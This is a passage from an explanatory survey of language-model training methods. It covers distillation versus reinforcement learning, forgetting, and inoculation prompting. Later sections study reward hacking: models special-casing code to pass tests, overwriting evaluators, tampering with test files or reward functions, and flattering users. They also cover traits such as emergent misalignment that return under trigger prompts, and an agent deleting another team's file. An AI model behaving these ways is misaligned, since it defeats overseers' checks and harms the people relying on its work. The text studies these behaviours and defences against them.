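*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares checkpoints from one model family, OLMo, which avoids some of the differences between families. The earliest checkpoints hardly improved with either correct or random rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards. At checkpoints from mid-training, a stage after the main pretraining, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy. So the effect isn't unique to Qwen, and it depends on what the model learned before reinforcement learning.

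These explanations could all be partly right, and the studies are hard to compare because they use different prompts, clipping settings and models. *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers test new training methods on several model families and include a run with a meaningless reward as a control. If that run improves scores almost as much as the real reward does, researchers can learn little about the real reward from the improvement.

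## Language models trained on demonstrations and on reward, compared

DeepSeek also had R1 write solutions and fine-tuned smaller models to reproduce them, a method called distillation. *DeepSeek-R1* compares distillation with reinforcement learning on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. One copy, the 32-billion-parameter model from the previous section, learned from rewards on mathematics, code and science problems. Another received only supervised fine-tuning, on 800,000 samples generated with R1.

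| Test | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on R1's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The AIME has only 30 problems, so a single run is a noisy measurement. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports that repeated runs of the distilled model scored from 60.0% to 80.0%, averaging about 71%, so even the lowest score was above 47.0%.

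### Why the copies won

The student learned from the solutions of R1, a model about 20 times as large, so it received the results of R1's reinforcement learning without having to perform that search itself. Smaller models often can't perform it. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME problems from reward alone, and they started repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. A 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in mathematics did better, reaching 22.3%, but a model of the same size fine-tuned on R1's solutions reached 55.5%.

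Far fewer solutions can be enough. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave R1 all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and kept one solution to each, right or wrong. After training on these solutions for five passes, Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.2% on AIME 2024. Other teams had published three models trained from the same base with reinforcement learning. The best of them, DAPO-32B, scored 50.6% after training on 17,000 problems.

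About 15% of R1's 920 solutions had the wrong answer, and fine-tuning raised the probability of those too. The student must have learned something besides correct answers. Hu and colleagues point to the style of reasoning. R1 and its student often used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" to question a step or change approach. The base model and DAPO-32B rarely used them. Reinforcement learning had changed how often the model used phrases that were already common, but had hardly increased the rare ones. R1-Zero did learn to write "wait" from reward alone, but it started from a much larger model.

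When the researchers blocked the student from producing these words, its AIME score fell to 50.3%. In some solutions it switched to Chinese to express the same doubts, so it had learned more than the words themselves. Blocking common words could also disrupt a model in other ways, so the drop may overstate how much expressing doubt helps.

Training on reward had given DAPO-32B a different habit. Every answer in its training data was a whole number. On a MATH-500 problem, it worked out 3/56 and then gave a whole number as its final answer.

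Copying doesn't always give the higher score. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), DAPO-32B averaged 93.6% over three tests, while a copy of R1 built on the same base averaged 91.4%. Both models scored close to the maximum, which leaves little room for the advantage that R1's copies had on AIME problems.

### One formula for both signals

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both use the slope of an answer's log-probability:

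supervised update = average over the demonstrations of 1 × slope of log p(answer)

reinforcement update = average over the model's own answers of advantage × slope of log p(answer)

Supervised fine-tuning is therefore a policy gradient on someone else's answers, with the advantage fixed at 1. Jiang and colleagues show that it can also be written as an average over the model's own answers, with a reward of 1/p(answer) for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for anything else. In the animal classifier, "dog" would earn 1/0.245 = 4.08, which cancels the factor of 0.245 that made learning from reward slower.

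This identity is impractical as a training method. If a demonstration has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the reward would have to be about 10⁶⁰, for an answer the model would never sample. The identity does show that supervised fine-tuning puts a very large weight on whatever the model gives a low probability. A method called DFT removes this weight by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability. For "dog", that turns the supervised slope of 0.755 into 0.185, the same as the expected slope from reward. Jiang and colleagues report that DFT helps models generalise.

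Training on demonstrations and training on reward can differ in who wrote the answers, how much weight each answer gets, and whether the model learns from wrong answers by becoming less likely to give them. Researchers can change one of these at a time to find out which matter.

### What the model forgets

Training on a new task can damage a model's older abilities. To measure this, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, using the same prompts for supervised learning and reinforcement learning. For mathematics, the supervised version learned from correct solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, while the reinforcement version used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested each on the new task and on six unrelated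 benchmarks.

Scores on the unrelated benchmarks barely changed as the models learned the new task with reinforcement learning, but they fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning, most of all for mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning on the chemistry questions produced the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model's answers. Suppose a model gives two correct answers, A and B, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2, and a wrong answer with probability 0.2. The always-correct policy closest to the original keeps A and B in the same proportion, at 0.75 and 0.25, and has a KL divergence of 0.22 from the original model. If every demonstration uses B, supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards answering only B, which is equally accurate but has a divergence of 1.61.

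They prove that policy gradient training ends at the nearest solution if the model fits its own correct answers almost exactly in each round and the network meets some conditions. Ordinary gradient steps don't fit the answers that closely. They shift probability toward the more common of two equally rewarded answers, as in the cat-and-dog example, so they would push A above 0.75. But even a policy that always chose A would have a divergence of only 0.51, less than a third of the divergence for B.

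To test the idea more thoroughly, the researchers trained a small network to recognise clothing and handwritten digits. Any even number counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd number for an odd one. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence on the digits, averaged over the original model's answers, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method they used. The version used in the KL penalty, which averages over the new model's answers, accounted for 93%. Measures of how much the parameters had changed accounted for only 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

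The supervised network was also trained on the correct labels closest to its original answers, and it then forgot less than the network trained on reward. So forgetting is caused by demonstrations that are far from what the model would have written, not by the supervised update itself.

Another experiment, on the chemistry questions, separated the source of the answers from the effect of wrong ones.

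| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's own answers | Little forgetting (REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0) | Little forgetting (GRPO) |
| Other sources' answers | More forgetting (supervised fine-tuning) | More forgetting (SimPO, a relative of DPO) |

Whether training also made wrong answers less likely mattered little here. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger shift on the new task damages old abilities, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

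### How many parameters change

One possible reason reinforcement learning has a gentler effect is that it leaves most of the network's parameters unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published checkpoints from before and after training. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of parameters were unchanged after reinforcement learning or preference training such as DPO (86.0% for R1-Zero). After supervised fine-tuning, only 6% to 15% were unchanged.

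The changed parameters were spread across almost all the network's weight matrices. In two experiments, the researchers repeated the training but froze every parameter that had not changed the first time. Each resulting model was nearly identical to the original trained model and scored at least as well overall.

Again, the source of the answers seemed to matter most. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of parameters unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping, which limits the size of updates, made almost no difference.

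However, much of the apparent lack of change comes from rounding. Developers usually store these models in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) calculates that a change disappears if it is smaller than about 1/256 of the parameter's value. For a parameter of 0.02, this threshold is about 0.00008. If each update moves the parameter by 0.000001, about 80 updates in the same direction must accumulate in a more precise copy of the parameter before the bfloat16 value changes.

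Several experiments support this explanation. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained in a 32-bit format, performance was the same but almost every parameter changed. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found the same dependence on precision in a model with 30 billion parameters. In *The Path Not Taken* (2025), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate, and most of the previously unchanged parameters started to change.

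Supervised fine-tuning changes far more parameters in the same number format, so rounding can't fully explain why so many stay unchanged after reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues repeated the measurement with a more careful test for equality and found that 36% to 92% of parameters were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. They also compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. When they compared pairs of runs in one layer, 55% to 60% of the parameters that changed in either run changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The starting model therefore partly determines where the larger changes occur.

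Reinforcement learning makes very small changes to most parameters but rarely leaves them completely unchanged, so the evidence supports a weaker claim than the original one. Small changes alone don't explain why models forget less, because parameter change predicted forgetting poorly in the digit experiment.

### Conflicts between tasks

The size of the changes matters more directly when developers merge models by combining the parameters of separately trained copies. If training for mathematics raises a parameter by 0.5 and training for code lowers it by 0.5, averaging the two copies cancels both changes.

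Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, code, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking, using either supervised learning or GRPO, then merged them in pairs. With TIES, a method designed to reduce conflicts between the merged models, the supervised models lost 19% of their average score and the GRPO models lost 7.1%. The gap was much smaller with plain averaging, where the supervised models lost 22% and the GRPO models lost 17%.

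They also measured the overall size of the parameter changes. For mathematics, it was 6.50 after supervised fine-tuning on outside answers, 2.36 after supervised fine-tuning on the model's own selected answers, and 0.78 after reinforcement learning. Using the model's own answers therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the reduction.

Ren and colleagues attribute some of the rest to advantages that shrink as the model improves. With rewards of 0 and 1 and the average reward as the baseline, the average size of the advantage is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time and 0.095 when it succeeds 95% of the time. GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation, which makes the decline smaller, from 1 to 0.44. In supervised fine-tuning, the weight on every demonstration stays at 1. The updates can still shrink, contrary to what Ren and colleagues suggest, because the slope gets smaller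 when the model gives the demonstrated tokens a high probability. But a demonstration usually contains many arbitrary choices of wording that remain hard to predict, and training on these keeps changing the parameters.

Wrong answers mattered more in Ren and colleagues' study than in Shenfeld and colleagues' test of forgetting. When Ren and colleagues removed wrong answers from GRPO training, mathematics accuracy fell from 64.6% to 58.5%, below the 61.9% from supervised fine-tuning, and merging did more damage. Both results may be right because the studies measured different things, and wrong answers could help a model learn a task and merge well without affecting how much it forgets.

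### When checking is easier than producing

These experiments compare rewards with demonstrations from another source. When training on human preferences, developers can use the same comparisons in two ways. They can train the language model on them directly, as DPO does, or train a reward model on them first and then use reinforcement learning. The second method often works better, which is harder to explain, because the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and sampling more answers doesn't add any.

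Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested several explanations in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* and found the most support for a gap between generating and verifying. For many tasks, a rule for checking an answer is simpler than a rule for producing one. For example, multiplying 83 by 97 confirms that they are factors of 8,051, but finding those factors takes a search. A reward model only has to learn the simpler rule, so it needs fewer comparisons. Reinforcement learning then uses computation instead of more human labels to search for a policy that scores well under that rule.

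Finding a checking rule first takes fewer comparisons because there are fewer possibilities to rule out. Suppose there are a million possible policies but only a thousand simple checking rules, each with its own best policy. If every comparison eliminates half of the remaining candidates, finding the right policy directly takes about 20 comparisons, while finding the right rule, which then determines the policy, takes about 10. This works only if one of the simple rules is correct. If the reward model learns a rule such as "longer is better", reinforcement learning will optimize just as strongly for long answers.

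If this account is right, reward should help less when checking a task is as complicated as doing it. The account also fits the success of models trained to copy R1, because R1's demonstrations gave them the results of a search it had already done.

### A teacher's grade for every token

One weakness of demonstrations is that during fine-tuning the student predicts each token after text written by the teacher, but later it has to continue from its own text, mistakes included. Jiang and colleagues note that these errors can compound. A student with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps, and the demonstrations may never have shown it how to recover.

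On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the attempt and the teacher grade every token. In a common version, the grade is:

grade for a token = log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the student gave a probability of 0.8 to a token it wrote and the teacher gives that token 0.2, the grade is −1.39. If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.9, the grade is 1.10. A solution of 1,000 tokens receives 1,000 grades, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning might provide only one. The average grade is the negative of the KL divergence between student and teacher, so it reaches its maximum of zero when the two assign the same probabilities.

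The signal comes from the student's own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, but contains nearly as much detail as a label. It measures agreement with the teacher rather than correctness, so if the teacher confidently makes an arithmetic mistake at some step, a student that gets the step right receives a negative grade.

The teacher can also be trained with reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model whose average mathematics score rose from 17.8% to 44.7% after 500 steps of reinforcement learning. A student could learn from such a model without repeating its search.

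Demonstrations are still better at introducing something the student almost never does. Suppose the teacher would write "wait" with probability 0.9 and some other token with probability 0.1, while the student gives them 0.001 and 0.999. Demonstrations sampled from the teacher give the logit of "wait" an average slope of 0.9 − 0.001, or about 0.9. In on-policy distillation, the average slope is the student's probability of "wait" times the difference between the grade for "wait" and the average grade. That is about 0.009, a hundredth of the slope from demonstrations.

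For the same reason, developers often start with demonstrations and switch to reward later. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to do tasks in Tibetan. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples so that it could reliably write in the right script, because otherwise the grader would have had little usable text to score. They then used GRPO to reward answers that matched the meaning of a reference answer. After training for translation, this model scored 5.15 points higher on a Chinese reading test than one trained only on demonstrations. Part of that advantage may come from the learning rate, which was 40 times lower for reinforcement learning.

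Demonstrations also remain useful where no grader is reliable. For tasks such as writing, DeepSeek relied on human-annotated examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. An intermediate version of R1, fine-tuned on a small set of readable solutions, followed instructions better than R1-Zero, scoring 71.7% on a test compared with 46.6%, but did worse on AIME 2024, scoring 59.0% compared with 77.9%. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems then raised its AIME score to 74.0% and left its instruction-following score almost unchanged, at 72.0%.

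## Experiments that keep the training signal and change the instruction

Each update to a language model depends on a prompt, an answer and the answer's weight (its advantage, or 1 for a demonstration). The prompt affects the update because the update uses the slope of log p(answer | prompt), where p is the probability of the answer after that prompt. The experiments so far mostly changed the answers or their weights, but researchers can also keep both fixed and change only the prompt. If the score alone determined what a model learns, this would make no difference.

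Two papers from October 2025, both titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), showed that changing the instruction can make a large difference to what a model learns. When training examples show an unwanted trait, a developer can add a request for that trait to each prompt, train on the unchanged answers, and leave the request out when people use the model. The trait is then usually much weaker than after ordinary training on the same answers.

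### Spanish in capital letters

Tan and colleagues took short math problems and had a language model rewrite their worked solutions in Spanish and in capital letters. After fine-tuning on these examples, GPT-4.1 also answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with "You always speak in Spanish" before every example and removed the instruction for testing. The resulting model answered in English, but still often in capitals. When the training instruction was to use capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with ordinary letters.

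Asking for Spanish also made GPT-4.1 learn the capitals less well, so the separation was imperfect. This side effect did not appear in a smaller Qwen model.

Both groups suggest that the request works because it already makes the model show the trait, which leaves training little to change. As in the animal classifier, the slope for the logit of the demonstrated option is 1 − p. Suppose that before training, the model answers in Spanish 1% of the time without the request and 99% of the time with it. A Spanish demonstration then has a slope of 0.99 without the request and 0.01 with it. If the model also writes in capitals 1% of the time, and the request doesn't affect this, the slope for capitals is 0.99 either way.

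The table shows the result of ten updates with a learning rate of 1. We assume that the request adds a fixed amount to the score for Spanish, and that training changes only the part of each score that all prompts share.

| Chance when the prompt contains no request | Spanish | Capitals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 1% | 1% |
| After training without the request | 83% | 83% |
| After training with the request for Spanish | 1.1% | 83% |

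*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) derives the same effect from the formula behind DPO, in which the implied reward is β × log(new probability / reference probability). Suppose an answer has probability 0.9 in the training data and 0.01 under the original model. With β = 1, the implied reward is 4.5. If a request raises the original model's probability to 0.8, the implied reward falls to 0.12.

Wichers and colleagues give a rough formula for how much of a trait remains:

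change without the request = k × (level in the training answers − level the request already produces)

Here k is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without the request. Suppose the training answers score 90 out of 100 for brevity and k is 1. If the request already makes the model score 80, training raises brevity in ordinary answers by 10 points. If the request makes the model score only 20, training raises brevity in ordinary answers by 70 points.

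The formula also predicts when an instruction will interfere with learning a wanted trait. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, asking for brevity during training left the model almost as playful as ordinary training did. But asking for playfulness also kept it from learning empathy, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic.

If the explanation is right, requests that produce more of the trait before training should protect better against learning it. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the two in four settings. Tan and colleagues tested the idea by first training a Qwen model to answer in Spanish after the otherwise meaningless sentence "You are Bob." That sentence then protected against learning Spanish about as well as an explicit request did. The effect was weaker in a matching experiment with "You are Alice" and capitals.

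### Code that cheats on its tests

Wichers and colleagues also applied the method to cheating. Each training prompt described a Python problem and showed one test, and each answer returned the value that the test expected. For example, one problem asked for a function that finds the smallest prime divisor, and its test expected 2 for the input 10. The answer was a function that always returns 2. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B only on such answers. They then ran its solutions to new problems on the visible test and two hidden ones, and counted a solution as cheating if it passed the visible test but failed the hidden ones.

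Wichers and colleagues trained a model on cheating answers, using prompts that asked for code that worked only on the provided test. The model cheated less and solved more problems than one trained on the same answers without the request. With two of the four requests they tried, it also solved more problems than before training, although every training answer was a cheat. When half of the training answers were honest, the model improved on its original score with all four requests. The researchers think the cheating answers still taught the model Python syntax and how to follow instructions. Unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid the language C#, worked much worse.

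The simple explanation doesn't fully fit the results for Qwen-2-7B, because none of the requests made it cheat before training, so 1 − p should have been close to 1 with or without them. Qwen-2-7B was a base model that followed instructions poorly, but it may have learned to follow the request within the first few updates, after which the slope would have shrunk. The experiment did not test this.

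The method is also sensitive to the wording of the instruction. In one experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave" was much less effective. In preliminary runs on cheating and on toxic replies, longer training seemed to weaken the protection.

In reinforcement learning, a model has to cheat before a grader can reward it for cheating. If cheating earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the expected slope is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of cheating, as it was for the animal classifier. Suppose the model cheats 1% of the time under one prompt and 50% of the time under another that asks it to cheat. Switching to the second prompt roughly halves the push from demonstrations but makes the first push from rewards 25 times as large. Training then has less left to change, but a request that works half the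 time could also help the model discover the cheat.

Results with reinforcement learning are mixed. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used arithmetic puzzles in which a model could tamper with the test file. Two Qwen models cheated almost every time when an instruction in the prompt pointed to the loophole, and almost never once the researchers removed that instruction. In Zhao and colleagues' coding tasks, a model trained with a request to cheat still cheated on 23% to 45% of the problems, depending on the test prompt, compared with about half for a model trained without the request. The margins of error were as large as 17 percentage points.

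### Changing the prompt after the answer

Both groups tested inoculation prompting on answers that already existed, whereas in recontextualisation the model writes new answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour. The developer then replaces that prompt with one that permits misbehaviour and trains the model on the same answers. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, reports that this reduced misbehaviour in four settings. Models became less likely to sacrifice the quality of their chat answers to satisfy evaluation criteria, to write special cases into code to pass incorrect tests, to overwrite the function that evaluated their code, and to flatter users. An ICLR version from the same year covered the first three settings.

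Swapping the instruction before training can reverse an update, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model writes 100 programs under the instruction "do not cheat". Ten pass by cheating, 40 pass honestly and 50 fail. The developer fine-tunes on the 50 that passed, so 20% of the training answers are cheats. Under the original instruction the model cheats 10% of the time, so the average slope for cheating is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and training makes cheating more common. Now suppose the developer trains on the same 50 programs with the instruction "cheating is fine", under which the model would cheat 60% of the time. The average slope is then 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so training makes cheating less common.

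But the benefit depends on the training method. If the developer uses all 100 programs, with the average reward of 0.5 as the baseline, the expected slope for cheating is 0.05 under either instruction. Swapping the prompt could then help only by limiting how far the increase in cheating spreads to other prompts. And because the answers come from one prompt and the slopes from another, the update is no longer the gradient of expected reward under either prompt, so Williams's theorem doesn't cover it.

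Another drawback is that a user who really wants a quick program that handles only one input may have more trouble getting it, because the method aims to make the model resist misbehaviour even when its instructions permit it.

### A trait tied to its prompt

The main objection to these methods is that training may still teach the trait but tie it to the prompt. The earlier table assumed that training changes only what all prompts share. The goblin example used a more realistic score, w₀ + w₁ × (prompt present), in which every update moves both weights equally. With this score, if training under a fixed prompt raises the chance of capitals from 1% to 83%, the chance without the prompt rises to only 18%, even if the prompt has nothing to do with capitals.

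*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* tested this in seven setups based on the two original papers. The researchers trained models under irrelevant prompts, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." In most setups, this weakened at least one of the traits in the training data, and in a few cases the effect was as large as that of a real request. In the Spanish and capitals setup, however, irrelevant prompts made the traits carry over better.

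Real requests often weakened the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. Replacing a single request with thousands of rephrasings usually restored much of the wanted trait, but in most cases it also brought back some of the unwanted one. The two-weight model may explain this if every wording has its own w₁. Each wording then appears too rarely for its w₁ to take up much of the change, so more of the change goes into w₀.

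These results rest on one training run per condition, so individual comparisons are noisy. They also don't show that inoculation is only a side effect of changing prompts, and the study concludes that when the method works well, it mostly targets the unwanted trait. Tan and colleagues also found that a prompt describing the model's code as often containing subtle errors worked, while a control prompt with very similar wording but no mention of errors did not.

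Even when the method works, a later prompt can bring the trait back. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts largely prevents this when the model is later given ordinary prompts. But Tan and colleagues found that telling a model trained this way "You write secure code" could bring the harmful answers back.

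*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports more such cases. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for legitimate purposes such as teaching. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions came with classroom wording similar to that of the training requests. GPT-4o, trained on the same data, barely showed the effect.

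Another experiment trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography. When asked its name in the format used for those answers, the model said Hitler 31% of the time. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training cut this rate to at most 1% in seven of ten runs. Repeating the instruction at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in some runs, despite its opposite meaning.

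In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for what such prompts have in common. They trained Qwen models on five kinds of bad advice, always under the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time under the training prompt. They then tried many other prompts and measured how closely the models' internal activations under each one resembled those from training. This similarity correlated with the rate of misaligned answers at 0.89, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the prompts' texts. For a habit of writing in capitals, text similarity did not help predict when the habit would return.

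The correlations fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that a habit spreads less when the training prompt moves the activations further from their usual values, but the correlations don't prove that similar activations cause the trait to return.

How much of the trait gets tied to the prompt seems to depend on how likely the request already makes the training answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers, with a prompt that requested wrong answers. When the model was later asked other questions with the same request in the prompt, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% of the time if another model had. They chose this test because Anthropic has used inoculation prompts in reinforcement learning, where a model also learns from its own answers. In two other models, misalignment increased with the loss on the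 training answers. This is consistent with the 1 − p explanation, since a high loss means the model still had a lot to learn even with the request in the prompt.

### Loosening the tie

Defenders of inoculation can reply that a trait does less harm if it appears only after unusual prompts than if it appears everywhere. Dubiński and colleagues accept this, as long as developers know that a model can pass standard tests and still have the trait.

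Newer versions of the method also try to weaken the link between the prompt and the trait. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes stratified inoculation, which puts the request on about three-quarters of the training data and other prompts on the rest. In every setup tested, replacing some of the answers under the request with clean ones made the request less likely to bring out the trait. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses an invented word for the request and compares the methods on a sports task. The table gives its results for a Qwen model. The trigger rate is how often a cue from training brought out the unwanted trait, and leakage is how strongly the trait appeared elsewhere.

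| Method | Trigger rate | Leakage, from 0 to 1 | Wanted trait kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No inoculation | 54.2% | 0.887 | 89.7% |
| Plain inoculation | 43.9% | 0.285 | 19.3% |
| Stratified inoculation | 32.1% | 0.137 | 96.2% |
| Invented word | 0.1% | 0.119 | 98.5% |

Plain inoculation reduced leakage but lost most of the wanted trait, consistent with the objection. The newer methods avoided that loss on this model, although results varied between models. Replacing flawed answers with clean ones also requires clean answers, which a developer who turns to inoculation may not have. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a related method that also uses an invented word, and found that prompts negating the word often still triggered the misbehaviour.

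An instruction in the training data affects what a model learns because it is part of the input. It changes how likely each answer is before the update and which parameters the update moves, but the update does not enforce it. Suppose a model cheats 10% of the time after "do not cheat" and 60% of the time after "cheating is fine". If a developer trains it on a cheating answer, the slope for cheating is 0.9 after the prohibition and 0.4 after the permission. The push towards cheating is therefore more than twice as strong after the prohibition as after the permission, and the model learns to cheat after reading "do not cheat".

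## OpenAI o3 and Anthropic's Hacker-Opus: do models trained on reward pursue reward?

Reinforcement learning makes a language model more likely to repeat whatever earned reward. The model might also come to aim at reward itself, by working out what the grader will reward and doing that. If the grader changes or disappears, a model with a habit of honesty would probably stay honest, but a model that is honest only because it expects a grader to check would have no reason to.

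### Why reward need not become a goal

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that networks trained with policy gradients don't generally try to get reward. In these methods the network never receives the reward, which the training procedure uses only to set the size of each update.

In Turner's example, a person trains a robot to throw away rubbish, pressing a button after each success. The updates strengthen whatever led to the success, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later finds out that the button controls its training, it could press the button itself, but no update has ever strengthened doing so. If the robot has come to care about clearing rubbish, it even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead.

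Sam Ringer's *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* (2022) makes the same argument with an analogy to dog breeding. Ringer thinks reinforcement learning is like asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do. Later generations sit on command, although no dog was ever given a treat. People more often compare reinforcement learning to giving a dog a biscuit when it sits, so that the dog sits because it wants biscuits. Ringer's view would explain why the CoinRun agent could learn to run right instead of seeking the coin, since the reward selected for both habits equally.

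Breeding isn't a perfect comparison either, because a breeder chooses among many animals, while gradient descent changes a single network. But earning high reward in training still doesn't show whether a network has a goal, or what that goal is.

Ringer also makes the stronger claim that a model won't learn the goal of getting reward, because it doesn't observe the reward. Critics have mostly attacked this claim.

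### Networks that keep track of reward

Some systems do search for high scores directly. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of Turner's argument, gives the examples of best-of-n sampling and AlphaZero, a game-playing program that looks ahead for moves with the best estimated chance of winning. But Turner limited the argument to methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which developers also use on language models, so we can't conclude much about chatbots from these examples.

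A better objection in the same discussion is that a policy gradient can itself produce a network that tracks reward. Suppose a network repeatedly chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives reward. A simple network with no input learns to choose left. If the reward then moves to the right lever, the network keeps choosing left until further training slowly reverses the habit. Suppose instead that a network with memory receives its past rewards as input and is trained in the same way on many games in which the reward sometimes switches levers. After a switch, this network goes unrewarded a few times and then changes levers, even though its parameters are frozen.

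To earn the most reward, such a network has to learn how many losses in a row should make it change levers. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, with a 1% chance of a swap after each round. After a long run of wins, there is a 98.7% chance that the current lever is still the good one. One loss lowers this to 94%, a second to 79% and a third to 49%, so the best policy is to change levers after three losses in a row. If swaps were five times as common, two losses would be enough. REINFORCE can train a network whose choices follow these probabilities, even though the algorithm never calculates them.

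A language model usually can't read its own reward, but it can often read test results or scoring instructions. It has also learned what graders and rewards are from its pretraining text, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has therefore dropped one of the 2022 arguments, which assumed that a network would develop other goals before it had any idea of reward. If reasoning about the grader helps the model score well, training can strengthen that reasoning.

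### Three explanations for the same cheating

Turner doesn't think reward hacking proves the critics right, because people use the term for two different things. A model might try to raise the reward number for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that computes it, or it might find an unintended solution, such as code that handles only the test cases. Almost all the cases Turner knew of were unintended solutions. In one Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model towards tampering, the model rewrote its own reward function in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

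Turner now considers it more likely than he did in 2022 that models will pursue reward, but he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce this spontaneously. He would be wrong if a model reliably chose reward over finishing the task when it could have only one, and interfered with the reward signal to get it. Some researchers think this standard is too strict, because a model that tampers with tests to "solve the task" can do much the same damage.

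At least three things could explain why a model cheats on its tests, and they lead to different predictions. It may have learned particular habits, such as skipping failing tests. It may be pursuing task success, and try to get the task accepted as finished any way it can. Or it may be pursuing reward, and do whatever it believes the grader will score highly.

| Situation | Learned habits | Task success | Reward |
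| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The grader wants a different style, but the task is the same | No change | No change | Adopts the new style |
| The grader prefers an honest failure to a finished task | No change | Finishes the task | Admits failure |
| Nothing suggests that a grader is present | Cheats if the task looks familiar | Cheats if it can't finish otherwise | Has no reason to cheat |

A real model could be a mixture of all three, and the mixture could differ between coding and conversation.

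The reasoning that a model writes before its answer doesn't reliably show whether it is pursuing reward or task success. A model that writes about wanting a high score may be using "score" loosely to mean doing well, or imitating what people have written about AI. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, cites a benchmark in which 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit justification. The benchmark's creator, Kunvar Thaman, thinks this suggests that models often treat exploits as legitimate problem-solving. That fits pursuing task success better than pursuing reward, but models can also write justifications for things they do for other reasons.

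### How often released models cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published new measurements of cheating by AI agents. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it shouldn't. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

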